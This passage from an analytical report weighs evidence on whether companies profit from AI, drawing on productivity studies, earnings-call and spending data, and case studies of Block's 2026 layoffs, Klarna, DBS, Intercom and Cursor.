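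The successful companies in the report mostly saved money by ending contracts with outside firms. Some saved $2 million to $10 million a year on outsourced customer service and document processing, and others cut outside agency spending by 30%, without large staff reductions or changes to their teams. Challapally and colleagues concluded that well-chosen tools "can deliver real value, even without major organizational restructuring". That conclusion is no more reliable than the 95% figure, because both rest on the same few successes.

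## Company accounts, disclosures and spending records

Executives can only estimate what AI has done for their firms. Researchers can avoid these estimates by using records that companies produce for other purposes, such as accounts, bills, staff profiles and transcripts of calls with investors. These records are fairly reliable on sales and headcount, but few show directly which firms use AI. Researchers have to infer AI use from indirect evidence, and their conclusions differ partly because they use different evidence.

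### Firms that hired AI specialists

A company that builds its own AI systems needs workers with AI skills, who usually list those skills on their résumés. In 2024 Babina, Fedyk and colleagues measured a firm's investment in AI by the share of its workers with AI skills. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (2026), Babina, He and Jiang built a new version of the measure that covers everything from older machine learning to generative AI and agents, and compared it with productivity at American public companies over 15 years.

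Between 2018 and 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with roughly one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year. Over the six years, the extra growth totalled 6.2 percentage points for sales per worker and 7.5 for total factor productivity (Long, 2026, *Fact of the Week*). Babina and her co-authors found no such link in the previous decade.

A standard deviation measures how much firms differ from one another, here in the growth of the share of their workers who have AI skills. A firm that already had many specialists and added none would score low. If this growth followed a bell curve, a firm one standard deviation above the average would be ahead of about 84% of firms. Hiring of AI specialists is probably much more lopsided, with a few technology companies far ahead of everyone else, which would make one standard deviation a large step for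 an ordinary company. The figure therefore compares heavy investors with moderate ones and does not estimate what a firm gains by giving its staff AI assistants.

Whether the investment was profitable depends on how many extra AI specialists one standard deviation represents. In the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 employees and $100 million of output, 6.2 points of extra growth is worth about $6 million a year by the end of the period. If each AI specialist costs $200,000 a year more than the employee they replaced, ten more specialists would cost an extra $2 million a year and the firm would probably make money. Forty more would cost an extra $8 million a year and the firm would lose money.

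The absence of gains in the previous decade has at least two possible explanations. AI may have been less useful then, or the gains may have been slow to arrive, since Babina writes that they build up over several years. The Dais' *Waiting for Takeoff* is consistent with a delay, as it found no significant relationship between AI adoption and TFP at Canadian firms one to two years after they adopted AI in 2020 or 2021. But Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, did find gains in the earlier period. They estimated that AI raised TFP by 8.87% at adopting firms, using a sample of American companies that held patents between 2011 and 2021. Companies that patent are unusual, and the measure of AI was different, so the conflicting results for that period could both be right.

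The study covers 2018 to 2024, and most of that period came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the measured gain must therefore come from older kinds of AI, such as systems that forecast demand or detect fraud. The study is better evidence that companies can profit from AI than that they are profiting from chatbots and agents.

### What the specialists built

Babina and her co-authors trace the gains to organisation capital, the durable knowledge held in a firm's systems, processes and routines. They used job descriptions to identify the jobs that build it. According to Long, 58% of AI jobs built organisation capital, compared with 31% of other jobs. The share rose from about half of AI jobs in 2010 to nearly two thirds in 2024, but stayed at about a third of other jobs.

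Babina and her co-authors found that the productivity gains came from AI jobs that turn employees' knowledge into systems the firm keeps. At an insurer, for example, such a job might involve turning what experienced claims staff know about fraud into a system that every claims handler uses, rather than answering requests for one-off forecasts. The gains were also larger at firms that started with less organisation capital, so a firm doesn't have to be well organised already to benefit.

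This supports the view that AI pays off through complementary investment and that handing out tools is not enough. The support for restructuring is less clear. Babina's examples of what these staff do include redesigning business processes, recording a company's knowledge and improving its decisions, and a firm can do the last two without changing anyone's manager. The result provides no evidence that cutting staff produced the gains.

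### Whether AI caused the gains

Productive companies can afford more AI specialists, so higher productivity could lead to hiring rather than result from it. According to Long, acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends, industry shocks and the pandemic do not explain the result. The check on earlier trends matters most because it accounts for firms whose productivity was already growing faster before they hired.

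It can't separate the effect of AI hiring from the effects of other changes made at the same time. A new chief executive might recruit AI staff, close the weakest factories and replace an old ordering system in the same two years, and the productivity gain would coincide with the AI hiring whichever change caused it. The finding about organisation capital helps to some extent. If AI hiring were only a sign of a prosperous firm, any AI job should go with higher productivity, not mainly the jobs that build lasting systems. But prosperous firms may also be better able to let specialists work on long-term projects, while struggling firms use them for urgent repairs.

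*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger method. It relied on what economists call an instrument, something that affects a firm's use of AI but has no other connection to its success. The instrument was the set of universities from which each firm had historically recruited, because some firms, largely by luck, had long hired from universities that later trained many AI specialists. The paper found that AI reduced demand for workers in the most exposed occupations, but that higher productivity at the firms using AI raised demand for labour and offset most of the loss. Universities that are strong in AI are often strong in other fields too, so firms that recruited from them may have had other advantages. Still, this is evidence that AI itself raised productivity. The one-point figure in *Canaries in the Gold Mine* probably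 reflects both the effect of AI and differences between the firms that adopt it and those that don't, so it makes sense to treat it as an upper estimate.

### Different records, different answers

Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, reviews the available data and argues that studies reach different conclusions because they measure different things. These include AI invention, AI use, the AI a firm builds itself, the AI it buys, and what investors expect rather than what has happened.

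| Trace of AI | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with AI skills | Firms that build their own systems | Firms that rent AI by subscription |
| AI patents | Invention | Firms that use other people's inventions |
| Statements to investors | What managers choose to mention | Firms that use AI without mentioning it |
| Payments to AI suppliers | When a firm buys and how much it spends | AI that comes bundled with other software |
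| Share prices | What investors expect | Whether the expected profit arrives |

A bank that buys an AI assistant for all its staff but employs no AI engineers would count as a non-investor by the first measure and an adopter by the fourth. *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (David, de Souza and Schommer, 2026) found that AI patents are associated with significant stock-market responses, which is good evidence about companies that invent AI but hardly any about a retailer that uses it.

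### Before and after ChatGPT

Listed companies hold a call with investors each quarter, and the transcripts cover far more firms than any survey of executives. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026), whose authors work at the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank, used 340,361 transcripts from 2010 to 2025. An AI model classified whether each relevant sentence showed the company using or investing in AI, and its labels matched those of human readers on 87% of 500 test sentences. A company counted as an adopter once it had described its own AI in two consecutive quarters.

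Companies that adopted AI were already larger and growing faster than others before they did so. Rice and Guerrini therefore matched 1,296 adopters with companies in the same sector that never adopted AI and had similar size, growth and profit margins. The table shows how much faster or slower the adopters then grew each year than their matches, in percentage points.

| Growth of adopters relative to similar firms | Before the last quarter of 2022 | From the last quarter of 2022 |
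|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.8 | +0.7 (could be chance) |
| Employment | −0.3 (could be chance) | −0.7 |
| Revenue per employee | −1.4 | +1.6 (borderline) |

Rice and Guerrini interpret the early losses as the cost of investing in AI before it produces a return, and the later figures as the first signs of that return, with AI starting to replace some labour. About half of the later gain in revenue per employee comes from slower growth in staff. The other half comes from an estimated rise in revenue, though the true effect could be zero. Profit margins before depreciation also rose by about two points, but this figure is less reliable because adopters' margins were already diverging from those of their matched firms.

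The improvement after 2022 is not necessarily due to ChatGPT. The later period includes companies that had adopted AI years earlier, and they may have done better because they had time to learn. The comparison can't separate these two explanations, and the difference matters to an executive deciding whether to start now or wait for better tools.

Rice and Guerrini also warn that a company may announce AI while carrying out a restructuring plan that the data don't show, and that plan could explain its slower growth in staff. Their method counts pilots as adoption, so some adopters had done little more than test a chatbot. The slowdown in hiring was largest at mid-sized companies. When Rice and Guerrini excluded American technology firms, the average fall in revenue growth was too small to distinguish from zero.

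### What firms spend on AI

Bills show when and how much a firm spent on AI more clearly than anything its managers tell investors. Ramp sells company cards and software for paying bills, so it can see when its customers start paying AI suppliers. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), by two Ramp employees and the chief economist of Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, matches these payments to staff numbers at 21,559 American firms. The staff numbers come from online professional profiles. A firm counted as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI.

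They split adopters by how much they spent per employee in the first three months. The top third spent an average of about $34 per employee a month, and the rest spent about $3. They estimate that over the two years after adoption, headcount at the heavy spenders was 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. Light spenders saw no detectable change.

The estimate compares each adopter with firms that adopted later and spent at a similar rate, because firms that never adopted were already growing much more slowly. Even so, the heavy spenders' headcount differed significantly from the comparison group's in 3 of the 11 months checked before adoption. By month 18, their estimated headcount lead had reached about 32%. These firms averaged 27 employees and spent about $900 a month on AI, or $11,000 a year. A 32% increase is eight or nine extra people,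 who would cost over $1 million a year at the group's average salary. It is hard to believe that $11,000 of AI caused all of that hiring. Venture capital may explain some of it. A third of all adopters had such backing, compared with a tenth of other firms, and a startup that has just raised money tends to buy software and hire people at the same time.

Ramp profits when customers spend more through its product, so it has an interest in finding that heavy AI spending goes with growth. A more basic limit is that headcount doesn't measure the return on AI, since a firm can hire because AI has made its staff more valuable or because it has spare cash. The study is still evidence that intensive AI use doesn't have to shrink a company, at least among small and fast-growing firms. Rice and Guerrini studied listed companies, which are mostly far larger, so the two results on employment don't necessarily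 conflict.

An earlier study with Ramp data, *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), comes closer to measuring a return. It looked at firms that had spent heavily on online freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. These firms later adopted AI more heavily, and spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance work. If the AI did the same work, they saved about 97 cents of each dollar cut. The true saving may be smaller, because some of the work may have moved to employees or stopped altogether, but it could still be large. Replacing a freelance contract with a subscription doesn't require a reorganisation, and the companies in the NANDA report that saved money by ending outside contracts did much the same thing.

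Government records have a different advantage, because companies don't choose what goes into them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers about their use of AI chatbots to official records of pay and hours. Rice and Guerrini place the work among studies that find wide use of AI but muted effects so far on employment, hours and measured productivity. Pay and hours would not reflect some gains. For example, a worker who finishes a report in half the time and uses the rest to improve a presentation still works the same hours for the same salary. But if AI had already let many employers manage with fewer staff, the effect should appear in records like these.

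### Why silence is not a zero

Stoller reported in *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix* (Fortune, 30 November 2026) that only 3% of nearly 17,000 AI projects at S&P 500 companies have a reported financial result, such as a cost saving or new revenue. Among the 479 projects that name Anthropic or its model Claude, the share is about 2.5%, or 12 projects. Most of the benefits companies report are time savings. The count comes from the AI-Driven Enterprise (AIDE) Institute, a venture of the MIT lecturer Paul Cheek. According to MIT News, the institute ranks 337 S&P 500 companies on how they use AI.

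The 3% is the share of projects that had a financial result and whose company reported it. It would be 3% if 3% of projects paid off and companies reported all of them, but also if 30% paid off and companies reported one in ten. The figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the share that paid off.

Companies have ordinary reasons not to report a result from AI. Domino's, the pizza chain, now spends $20 to $30 a week on AI agents that track competitors' prices, according to Brainbase Labs, which runs them. It used to pay outside consultants thousands of dollars a month. If the consultants cost $5,000 a month, the company would save nearly $59,000 a year by spending about $1,300, a return on investment of roughly 4,500% before the cost of setting up the agents. That saving is too small to matter to investors in a company of that size. Other projects are too new to have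 a result, and some companies never worked out what they gained, such as the one Peck described, which had a $10 million AI bill.

This defence is limited because listed companies want investors to think well of their AI plans. Block's shares jumped after its announcement, and a company whose AI had clearly added several percentage points to its margin would very probably mention it. The lack of such disclosures is decent evidence that there have not been many large gains, but weak evidence about small ones.

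Counts like this also depend on which sources researchers use. *Beyond the Buzz*, by the marketing agency One North, found that S&P 500 companies reported tangible returns 21% of the time on their earnings calls between early 2024 and mid-2025. That is seven times the AIDE figure for the same group of companies, though neither number is precise enough to be conclusive.

Company filings have become vaguer about AI. Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, used a language model and 1,000 hand-checked passages to classify what S&P 500 companies wrote about AI in their filings to the US securities regulator. Passages about AI were 6.3 times as frequent in 2023–2025 as in 2017–2022, but statements that the company was using AI were only 3.3 times as frequent, so their share of the total fell from 26% to 13%. Most of the growth was in general or unclear text rather than plans or pilots.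 Karasan does not treat the absence of AI from a filing as evidence that the company has none.

Firms that do give details about their AI use seem to grow faster. Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* reports on a study of 564 companies by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Larridin, a company that scores other firms on their use of AI. Companies whose annual reports described their AI systems and results most specifically had revenue growth 8 percentage points higher than the least specific companies, after adjusting for industry, size and earlier growth. Their operating margins were no better. The growth may have come first, since a growing company has more to describe and more staff to measure it. If so, silent companies are not a random sample, and the projects companies don't discuss probably succeed less often than those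 they do.

### What a flat average can hide

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, uses company accounts, which avoids the problem of disclosure. According to data that Peck reports, revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at S&P 500 companies outside the Magnificent Seven, a group of very large technology companies that includes Nvidia and Microsoft. Slok concluded that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech".

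The average margin would look flat even if some of these companies had gained a lot. MarketScale's *Only 11% of S&P 500 firms have deeply integrated AI* reports that only 21% of the companies had put AI into regular production by 2025, and that about two thirds of the deepest users were technology companies. If AI had raised margins from 12% to 14% at 10% of the firms in Slok's comparison and the others had gained nothing, the average would have risen only to 12.2%, assuming firms of similar size. A small change in wages or interest costs could easily cancel that out. Acharya and colleagues' estimates show the same effect, with TFP gains of 8.87% for adopters, losses of 0.7% for other firms, and a rise of only 0.61% overall.

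This also explains how Slok's data and Babina's can both be right. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* compares firms with one another, and the firms that invest most in AI can pull ahead of the rest without moving the average much. Still, the flat figures limit how large and widespread the gains could be. If half of these companies had gained two points of margin, the average would have risen by a full point unless other costs had risen by the same amount.

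Slok's comparison would also miss any gains that competition has already passed on to customers as lower prices, because revenue per worker and margins can then both stay flat. For example, if every insurer handles claims more cheaply and cuts its prices, each employee handles more policies but each policy brings in less.

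## Firms that restructured around AI

Flat averages for the S&P 500 could hide a few companies that reorganised and did very well, so it helps to examine companies individually. But a single company has no comparison group, and nobody can observe how Block would have done in 2026 with its old workforce. The best substitute is to compare a company's results with its earlier growth rate and what its managers expected before the change, and to credit the reorganisation only with any gains beyond those.

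Block is the most informative case because it cut a large share of its staff on a known date and publishes detailed quarterly accounts.

### How Block chose the number

Dorsey and other Block executives tried new AI models over the holidays at the end of 2025 and became convinced that the company should be much smaller. Burleigh (2026), in *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process*, reports how they decided on the size of the cut. They asked how many people Block needed to keep its services running, then to satisfy its regulators, and finally to meet its promises to investors and rebuild itself around AI. They settled on a cut of about 40%, which left a few spare people in case they had miscalculated, and Dorsey says they did make mistakes. The decision took about three weeks.

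Dorsey said the people who stayed would work in "smaller and flatter teams". Block also narrowed what it would build to four things: basic services such as payments and loans, the apps that deliver them, AI that offers customers advice before they ask, and an AI model to coordinate the company's own operations. In July it launched Buzz, an internal system where people and AI agents work together. Buzz is the closest Block has come in its releases to Dorsey's plan for software that passes on information in place of managers.

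Block had already reorganised in 2024 by changing its reporting lines. Before the big cut, it told investors that organising staff by function had been a key driver of its efficiency gains and that it expected more (Block, 2025). Some improvement in 2026 was therefore likely whatever Dorsey decided that winter.

### Where the extra profit came from

Block's main measure of sales is gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of providing its services. In the third quarter of 2026, gross profit was 22% higher than a year earlier. Shaju and Srivastava (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, that adjusted operating income rose 92%, from $480 million to $923 million. The table adds earlier quarters from Block's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The cut came on 26 February 2026, in the first quarter.

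| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit, growth on a year earlier | 18% | 24% | 27% | 25% | 22% |
| Consumer loans issued, growth on a year earlier | 51% | 69% | 82% | 59% | 40% |
| Adjusted operating income | $480m | $588m | $728m | $864m | $923m |
| Operating income by standard accounting | $409m | $485m | −$172m | $447m | about $440m |

Block's gross profit growth was speeding up before the cut and has slowed since the quarter of the cut. In November 2025, before the cut, Block set a 2026 gross profit target of about $12 billion, according to the financial data site Fintool. It now expects $12.63 billion, about 5% more. That is a good result, but a cut that made the whole company much better at building products should eventually lead to faster growth, and so far it hasn't.

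Block's profit rose much faster than its sales. Its accounts allow a rough breakdown of the $443 million increase in adjusted operating income between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* reports that Block expects the February restructuring to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. Losses on loans and payments rose by about $240 million, to $602 million. Block counts these losses as an operating expense, so they reduce operating income but not gross profit.

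| Change between Q3 2025 and Q3 2026 | Effect on adjusted operating income |
|---|---|
| Higher gross profit | about +$570m |
| Higher losses on loans and payments | about −$240m |
| Savings from the February cut | +$200m to +$225m |
| Other costs, such as marketing (the remainder) | about −$90m to −$110m |
| Total | +$443m |

The staff cut accounts for about half of the increase. Without it, adjusted operating income would have been roughly $700 million to $725 million, 45% to 50% more than a year earlier. It had grown 46% in the last quarter before the cut, so Block's profits would probably have kept growing at about the same rate with the old workforce. The cut roughly doubled that rate for a year.

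24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes almost all of the rise in profit to lending by Cash App, Block's consumer payments app. This overstates lending's contribution. In the second quarter, the division that includes most of Block's loans produced $387 million of the $629 million increase in gross profit, or 62%. If it produced the same share in the third quarter, it added about $350 million, and the extra losses would have offset about two thirds of that. Lending would then account for about a quarter of the rise in profit, and the rest of the business, after its higher costs, for the remainder. This estimate is rough, since some of the losses come from card payments and from instalment purchases whose gross profit Block records in another division.

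Part of the growth came from hiring salespeople. In the first quarter Block expanded the team that visits shops and restaurants to sign them up for Square, its service for merchants. In the second quarter its spending on sales and marketing rose 21% from a year earlier, while its spending on product development fell 16% because of the job cuts. Square's American payment volume then had its fastest growth since 2023. Block's reorganisation moved money from building software to selling it at least as much as it replaced people with AI.

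Adjusted operating income leaves out the cost of the cut itself, which Baller Alert puts at $495 million in restructuring charges through September. At savings of about $850 million a year, Block recovers that in about seven months. Operating income by standard accounting includes these charges and others, mainly for legal disputes. It was about $715 million in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $1,222 million in the same months of 2025. The restructuring charges should largely disappear from next year's accounts, and the savings should continue.

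### What AI contributed at Block

Block's chief operating officer, Owen Jennings, expects the company to earn its first revenue directly from AI tools in the fourth quarter of 2026, Shaju and Srivastava report. Through September, therefore, generative AI could have raised profit only indirectly, by helping Block build better products or operate with fewer people.

There is little sign yet of the first. Moneybot, an assistant in Cash App that warns users about problems such as forgotten subscriptions, had over a million weekly users by summer, less than 2% of Cash App's 59 million monthly customers. Block's lending business does depend on AI in a broader sense, since the company uses machine learning to decide whom to lend to. But Block has done that for more than fifteen years, and doing it didn't require cutting 4,000 people.

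The better evidence concerns engineering. Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, reports that by mid-April each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to live code as in January. AI tools were reviewing over 90% of proposed changes, and an agent called Builderbot was making 15% of changes with a person giving only the final approval. The rate of faults after a change was more than 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier.

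Output per engineer rises automatically when a company dismisses engineers and the remaining ones keep up the same total. If engineering at Block shrank by 40%, like the rest of the company, then 2.5 times as many changes per engineer means about 1.5 times as many in total, an increase that is hard to explain without AI. But the customer-support software company that He and colleagues studied also doubled its pull requests per developer by giving staff unlimited AI tools and a target. The tools may have produced most of Block's gain in output, and the layoffs may only have determined whether Block used that gain to make more software or to cut its payroll. The fault rate is also an imperfect measure because it is calculated per change, so an agent that makes thousands of small, safe changes lowers it even if the number of faults stays the same. Block itself credits part of the improvement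 to a wider effort on reliability.

AI therefore contributed between very little and about half of the $443 million. The share is very little if Block could have run with 6,000 people anyway, and about half if it needed every dismissed employee until the AI tools arrived.

### Whether AI was a pretext

Many critics think the first of these is closer to the truth. According to Angelo, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics reported in January 2026, a month before Block's announcement, that many layoffs chief executives had blamed on AI resulted from earlier overhiring. A chief executive who blames AI looks far-sighted and avoids admitting to overhiring, which in Block's case was Dorsey's mistake.

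Block's history fits this explanation well. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey told staff that it had grown much faster than its business and revenue. He capped headcount, then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025, according to *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026) from The Block, an unrelated news site. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) notes that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. In early February 2026, less than three weeks before the AI announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of staff were already at risk of losing their jobs in a more ordinary efficiency drive. That would be about 1,000 people, or a quarter of those who eventually lost their jobs.

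Dorsey agreed with critics that Block had overhired during the pandemic, and blamed this partly on building separate organisations for Square and Cash App. But he said he had corrected that in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). He also said that Block's gross profit per employee had been about $500,000 from 2019 to 2024, and that he was now aiming for more than $2 million (Brady, 2026, *3 questions every CEO needs to ask*).

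Block's accounts partly support him. In 2025 the company made $10.36 billion of gross profit with somewhat more than 10,000 people, or about $1 million each. That was already twice the gross profit per person of the hiring boom, so the boom alone can't explain the next cut. His target is also within reach, since gross profit of $12.63 billion with 6,000 people would be $2.1 million each. Most of that doubling would come from the smaller headcount, though, because gross profit would grow by a factor of only about 1.2.

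His answer is weaker on whether Block still needed all 10,000 employees in early 2026. The years from 2019 to 2024 are a lenient standard, because they include the years when he admits the company was overstaffed. Brady points out that five months before the layoffs Block spent $68 million to fly its staff to a company event with the rapper Jay-Z, which suggests it still had other savings to make. Dorsey's team started by asking how few people could keep the services running, and most large companies that asked this would find spare staff, with or without AI. Elon Musk made deep cuts at Twitter in late 2022, before companies had capable AI agents, and the service kept running, though Brady notes that Musk had to rehire some of the people he had dismissed.

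Dorsey has also blamed the dismissals on a chain of command that slowed the flow of information, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), a Spanish news report from December. That reason has little to do with AI or overhiring, since a company could remove slow layers of management at any time. The AI and overhiring explanations are probably both partly true. Block had more people than it needed, and better AI tools raised the number it could do without. How much each contributed matters a great deal for other firms, because a company that never overhired can't expect the same savings.

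### More cuts in November

Dorsey had argued for one large cut because repeated rounds are "destructive to morale". On 4 November 2026, the day after its third-quarter results, Block told more employees that it was cutting their jobs. Business Insider, which saw the internal message, reported the cuts, and Baller Alert, an entertainment site, summarised its report. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and a group that produces training and help content. The message referred to better tools for routine tasks but did not mention AI. Block declined to comment and has not disclosed how many jobs it cut.

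These cuts could mean that the AI tools kept improving and Block needed still fewer people, as Dorsey's argument predicts. They could equally mean that the first calculation was wrong, or that a company whose loan losses were up 66% was looking for other savings. Without knowing how many cuts there were, it's hard to say more, but they do weaken the idea that restructuring around AI is a one-time step. Block says the February restructuring ended in the second quarter.

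### Firms that changed something else

Block reduced its workforce, while Intercom, which sells customer-service software, rebuilt its product. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Intercom was ten years old and had almost stopped growing. Its co-founder Eoghan McCabe had returned as chief executive a month earlier. He feared that if chatbots replaced customer-service staff, nobody would need the software those staff used. The Deccan Herald reports that Intercom released an AI customer-service agent within three months. McCabe says Intercom's growth then soared and its recurring revenue reached nearly $100 million a year. That figure is probably for the AI agent alone, since the company already earned more than that.

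Intercom's growth was near zero before it launched its agent, so it is reasonable to credit the agent with most of the recovery. Some of the agent's revenue may have replaced subscriptions that existing customers would otherwise have kept, so the net gain may be smaller than the headline figure. But without a different product to sell, Intercom would probably have declined. Its recovery is good evidence that an established firm can compete with startups such as Sierra and Decagon, but little evidence on whether a firm should flatten its management, as Dorsey recommends.

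Being built on AI did not always protect a firm. Jasper sold a writing tool for marketers that ran on OpenAI's models, and investors valued it at $1.5 billion in 2022. After ChatGPT came out, many users went straight to OpenAI, and Jasper began to cut the internal value of its shares. It later recovered by expanding into software that runs whole marketing campaigns. Other firms have adopted AI only in name. Omari Rigg, who mentors startups, told the Deccan Herald that he often sees companies switch to a web address ending in ".ai" and rewrite their marketing without doing anything new. Investors say such rebranding mostly doesn't work.

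Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, shows what can go wrong when a firm uses the gains from AI to employ fewer people. In early 2024 it introduced an AI assistant for customer service. Klarna said that in its first month the assistant handled two thirds of chats, did the work of 700 full-time agents and resolved problems in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected this to add $40 million to profit that year, or about $57,000 per agent's work. Klarna had also stopped hiring, and its workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later.

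In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that service quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept its AI assistant, which by late 2025 it credited with the work of more than 850 agents, but gave up the assumption that it could remove nearly all the people around the tool.

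Klarna would almost certainly have shrunk even without AI. Investors had cut its valuation from about $46 billion to under $7 billion in 2022, and it had already laid off about 10% of its staff that spring. Outside contractors employed many of the agents whose work the assistant took over, so part of the saving resembles what the companies in the NANDA report gained by ending outside contracts.

The Singapore bank DBS reorganised earlier and more gently. Years before ChatGPT, it put its business and technology staff into joint teams, each led by one person from each side. DBS estimated that AI brought it S$750 million in extra revenue and avoided costs in 2024, about twice the S$370 million for 2023. The 2024 figure is roughly 3% of the bank's income. In early 2025, DBS said it expected to need about 4,000 fewer temporary and contract workers over three years, and that permanent staff would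 not be affected.

The estimate is DBS's own, and much of it comes from older kinds of AI, such as models that predict which customers want which product. Rising interest rates also lifted most banks' profits in those years, so DBS's overall results can't confirm the figure. Still, DBS had settled into its reorganised structure long before the newer tools arrived, which is the right order if the complementarity argument holds. Of these cases, DBS's reorganisation also seems the least motivated by a wish to cut staff.

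### A return without restructuring

Domino's replaced outside consultants with AI agents that track prices at a small fraction of the cost. It didn't have to remove a layer of management or create new reporting lines, because the work had always been done outside the company.

The saving is the vendor's own figure and measures only the bill, not whether Domino's sets better prices than before. Without AI, the company might have found a cheaper consultant or stopped buying the service, in which case the saving due to AI is smaller. Even so, the project cost so little that it would almost certainly have paid for itself.

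A company would need more than 14,000 projects of this size, each saving about $59,000 a year, to match the $850 million that Block expects from its cut. Paul Cheek of MIT, whose institute collected the Domino's example, told Stoller that too many companies are content with quick savings of this type, such as dropping outside vendors. His institute found that the financial gains companies report come from specific workflows, not company-wide change. He suggests that companies pick one process that crosses departments, such as hiring, and redesign it so that agents write the advertisement, screen applicants and schedule interviews while a person approves each step. He thinks this could cut weeks to days, but the example is hypothetical. It falls between the Domino's and Block examples, since it would change the work of several departments without necessarily removing any.

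### How many companies have followed Block

In August 2026 Dorsey said that Block was shipping products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). He had predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, a period that runs to the end of February 2027.

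Nobody seems to have counted the companies that have followed Block, and layoffs are a poor guide. Technology companies had dismissed more people by August 2026 than in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026), which lists Zillow and Etsy among those making major cuts. But that total covers workers in one industry and includes people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. Some well-known examples also came before Block, such as Salesforce, which had already cut 4,000 customer-support jobs and linked this to AI.

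In McKinsey's survey from May and June 2026, 14% of respondents said AI had reduced their organisation's workforce in the past year, and a little over a quarter said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned its workflows because of AI. Redesigning workflows is a much smaller change than cutting layers of management and 40% of staff, as Block did. The share of organisations that have restructured on that scale must be far smaller than either figure.

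Census Bureau data make the prediction look even less likely. In early October 2026, only about a quarter of American businesses used AI at all, and about 41% of those with 250 or more employees did. Even if all of them had restructured, they would not be a majority. Surveys that count any kind of automation as AI find more users, and Dorsey may have meant only large companies or technology firms. A majority of those is at least possible, but most of them would have to restructure in three months, and the available evidence suggests that only a small minority did so in the first nine.

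## Whether competitors and investors are forcing the change

Few companies have restructured as deeply as Block, but others may have to in order to survive or stay independent. The pressure could come from rivals that use AI to charge less, customers who use AI to do the work themselves, or investors and directors who demand change.

### Rivals built on AI

The company behind Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, is one of the fastest-growing AI-native firms. Cursor launched in March 2023, and by 2026 the company had 700 staff and annualised sales of $2.7 billion, according to Bao's (鲍) history of the company for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*. That is about $3.9 million in sales per employee, ten times the figure for the median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey of American finance executives.

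By contrast, Legora, a Swedish company that sells AI software to lawyers, had more than 1,000 staff when its annual sales passed $200 million in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides*. That is about $200,000 per employee, roughly half the figure for the median firm in the same survey. In June Legora had about 650 employees and planned to have about 1,500 by the end of the year, according to Eriksson (2026) in *Legora ska dubbla antalet anställda*. A company built around AI can therefore still need many people, in Legora's case partly because it sells to law firms from 18 offices.

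Sales per employee also leave out what it costs to provide the service. Bao reports that Cursor persistently spent more on serving customers than they paid, so its gross margin (the share of sales left after those direct costs) was negative. Gosher (2026), writing for the investment firm Insight Partners in *How cloud-native CEOs can pivot to move at the speed of AI*, puts gross margins at 20% to 40% for AI-native firms, against more than 80% for older software companies. If a newcomer sells $1 million per employee at a 30% margin and an older company sells $350,000 at 80%, the newcomer has nearly three times the sales per employee but only 7% more gross profit per employee ($300,000 against $280,000).

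Both companies sell largely to established firms. Cursor's customers include 60% of the Fortune 500, and Legora's include more than half of the 50 highest-grossing American law firms. Their growth is good evidence that established firms are buying AI, but weaker evidence that companies are losing to AI-native rivals. Older software suppliers may have lost some of these sales, and the rest may be new spending.

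Cursor itself came under pressure from a rival, Anthropic. In Cursor's early days, its payments to use Anthropic's models made up 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an employee whose account Bao cites. Anthropic then released its own coding agent, Claude Code, and by February 2026 its annual sales were about $500 million higher than Cursor's. Many developers announced that they were switching. Cursor, which was also having trouble raising money, called an urgent staff meeting and built a cheaper model of its own. In August SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in shares (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

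Giving up its independence was not a disaster for Cursor's owners. But Cursor did so despite having few employees and no old hierarchy to dismantle, mainly because it depended on a supplier that became a competitor.

### Annualised and earned revenue

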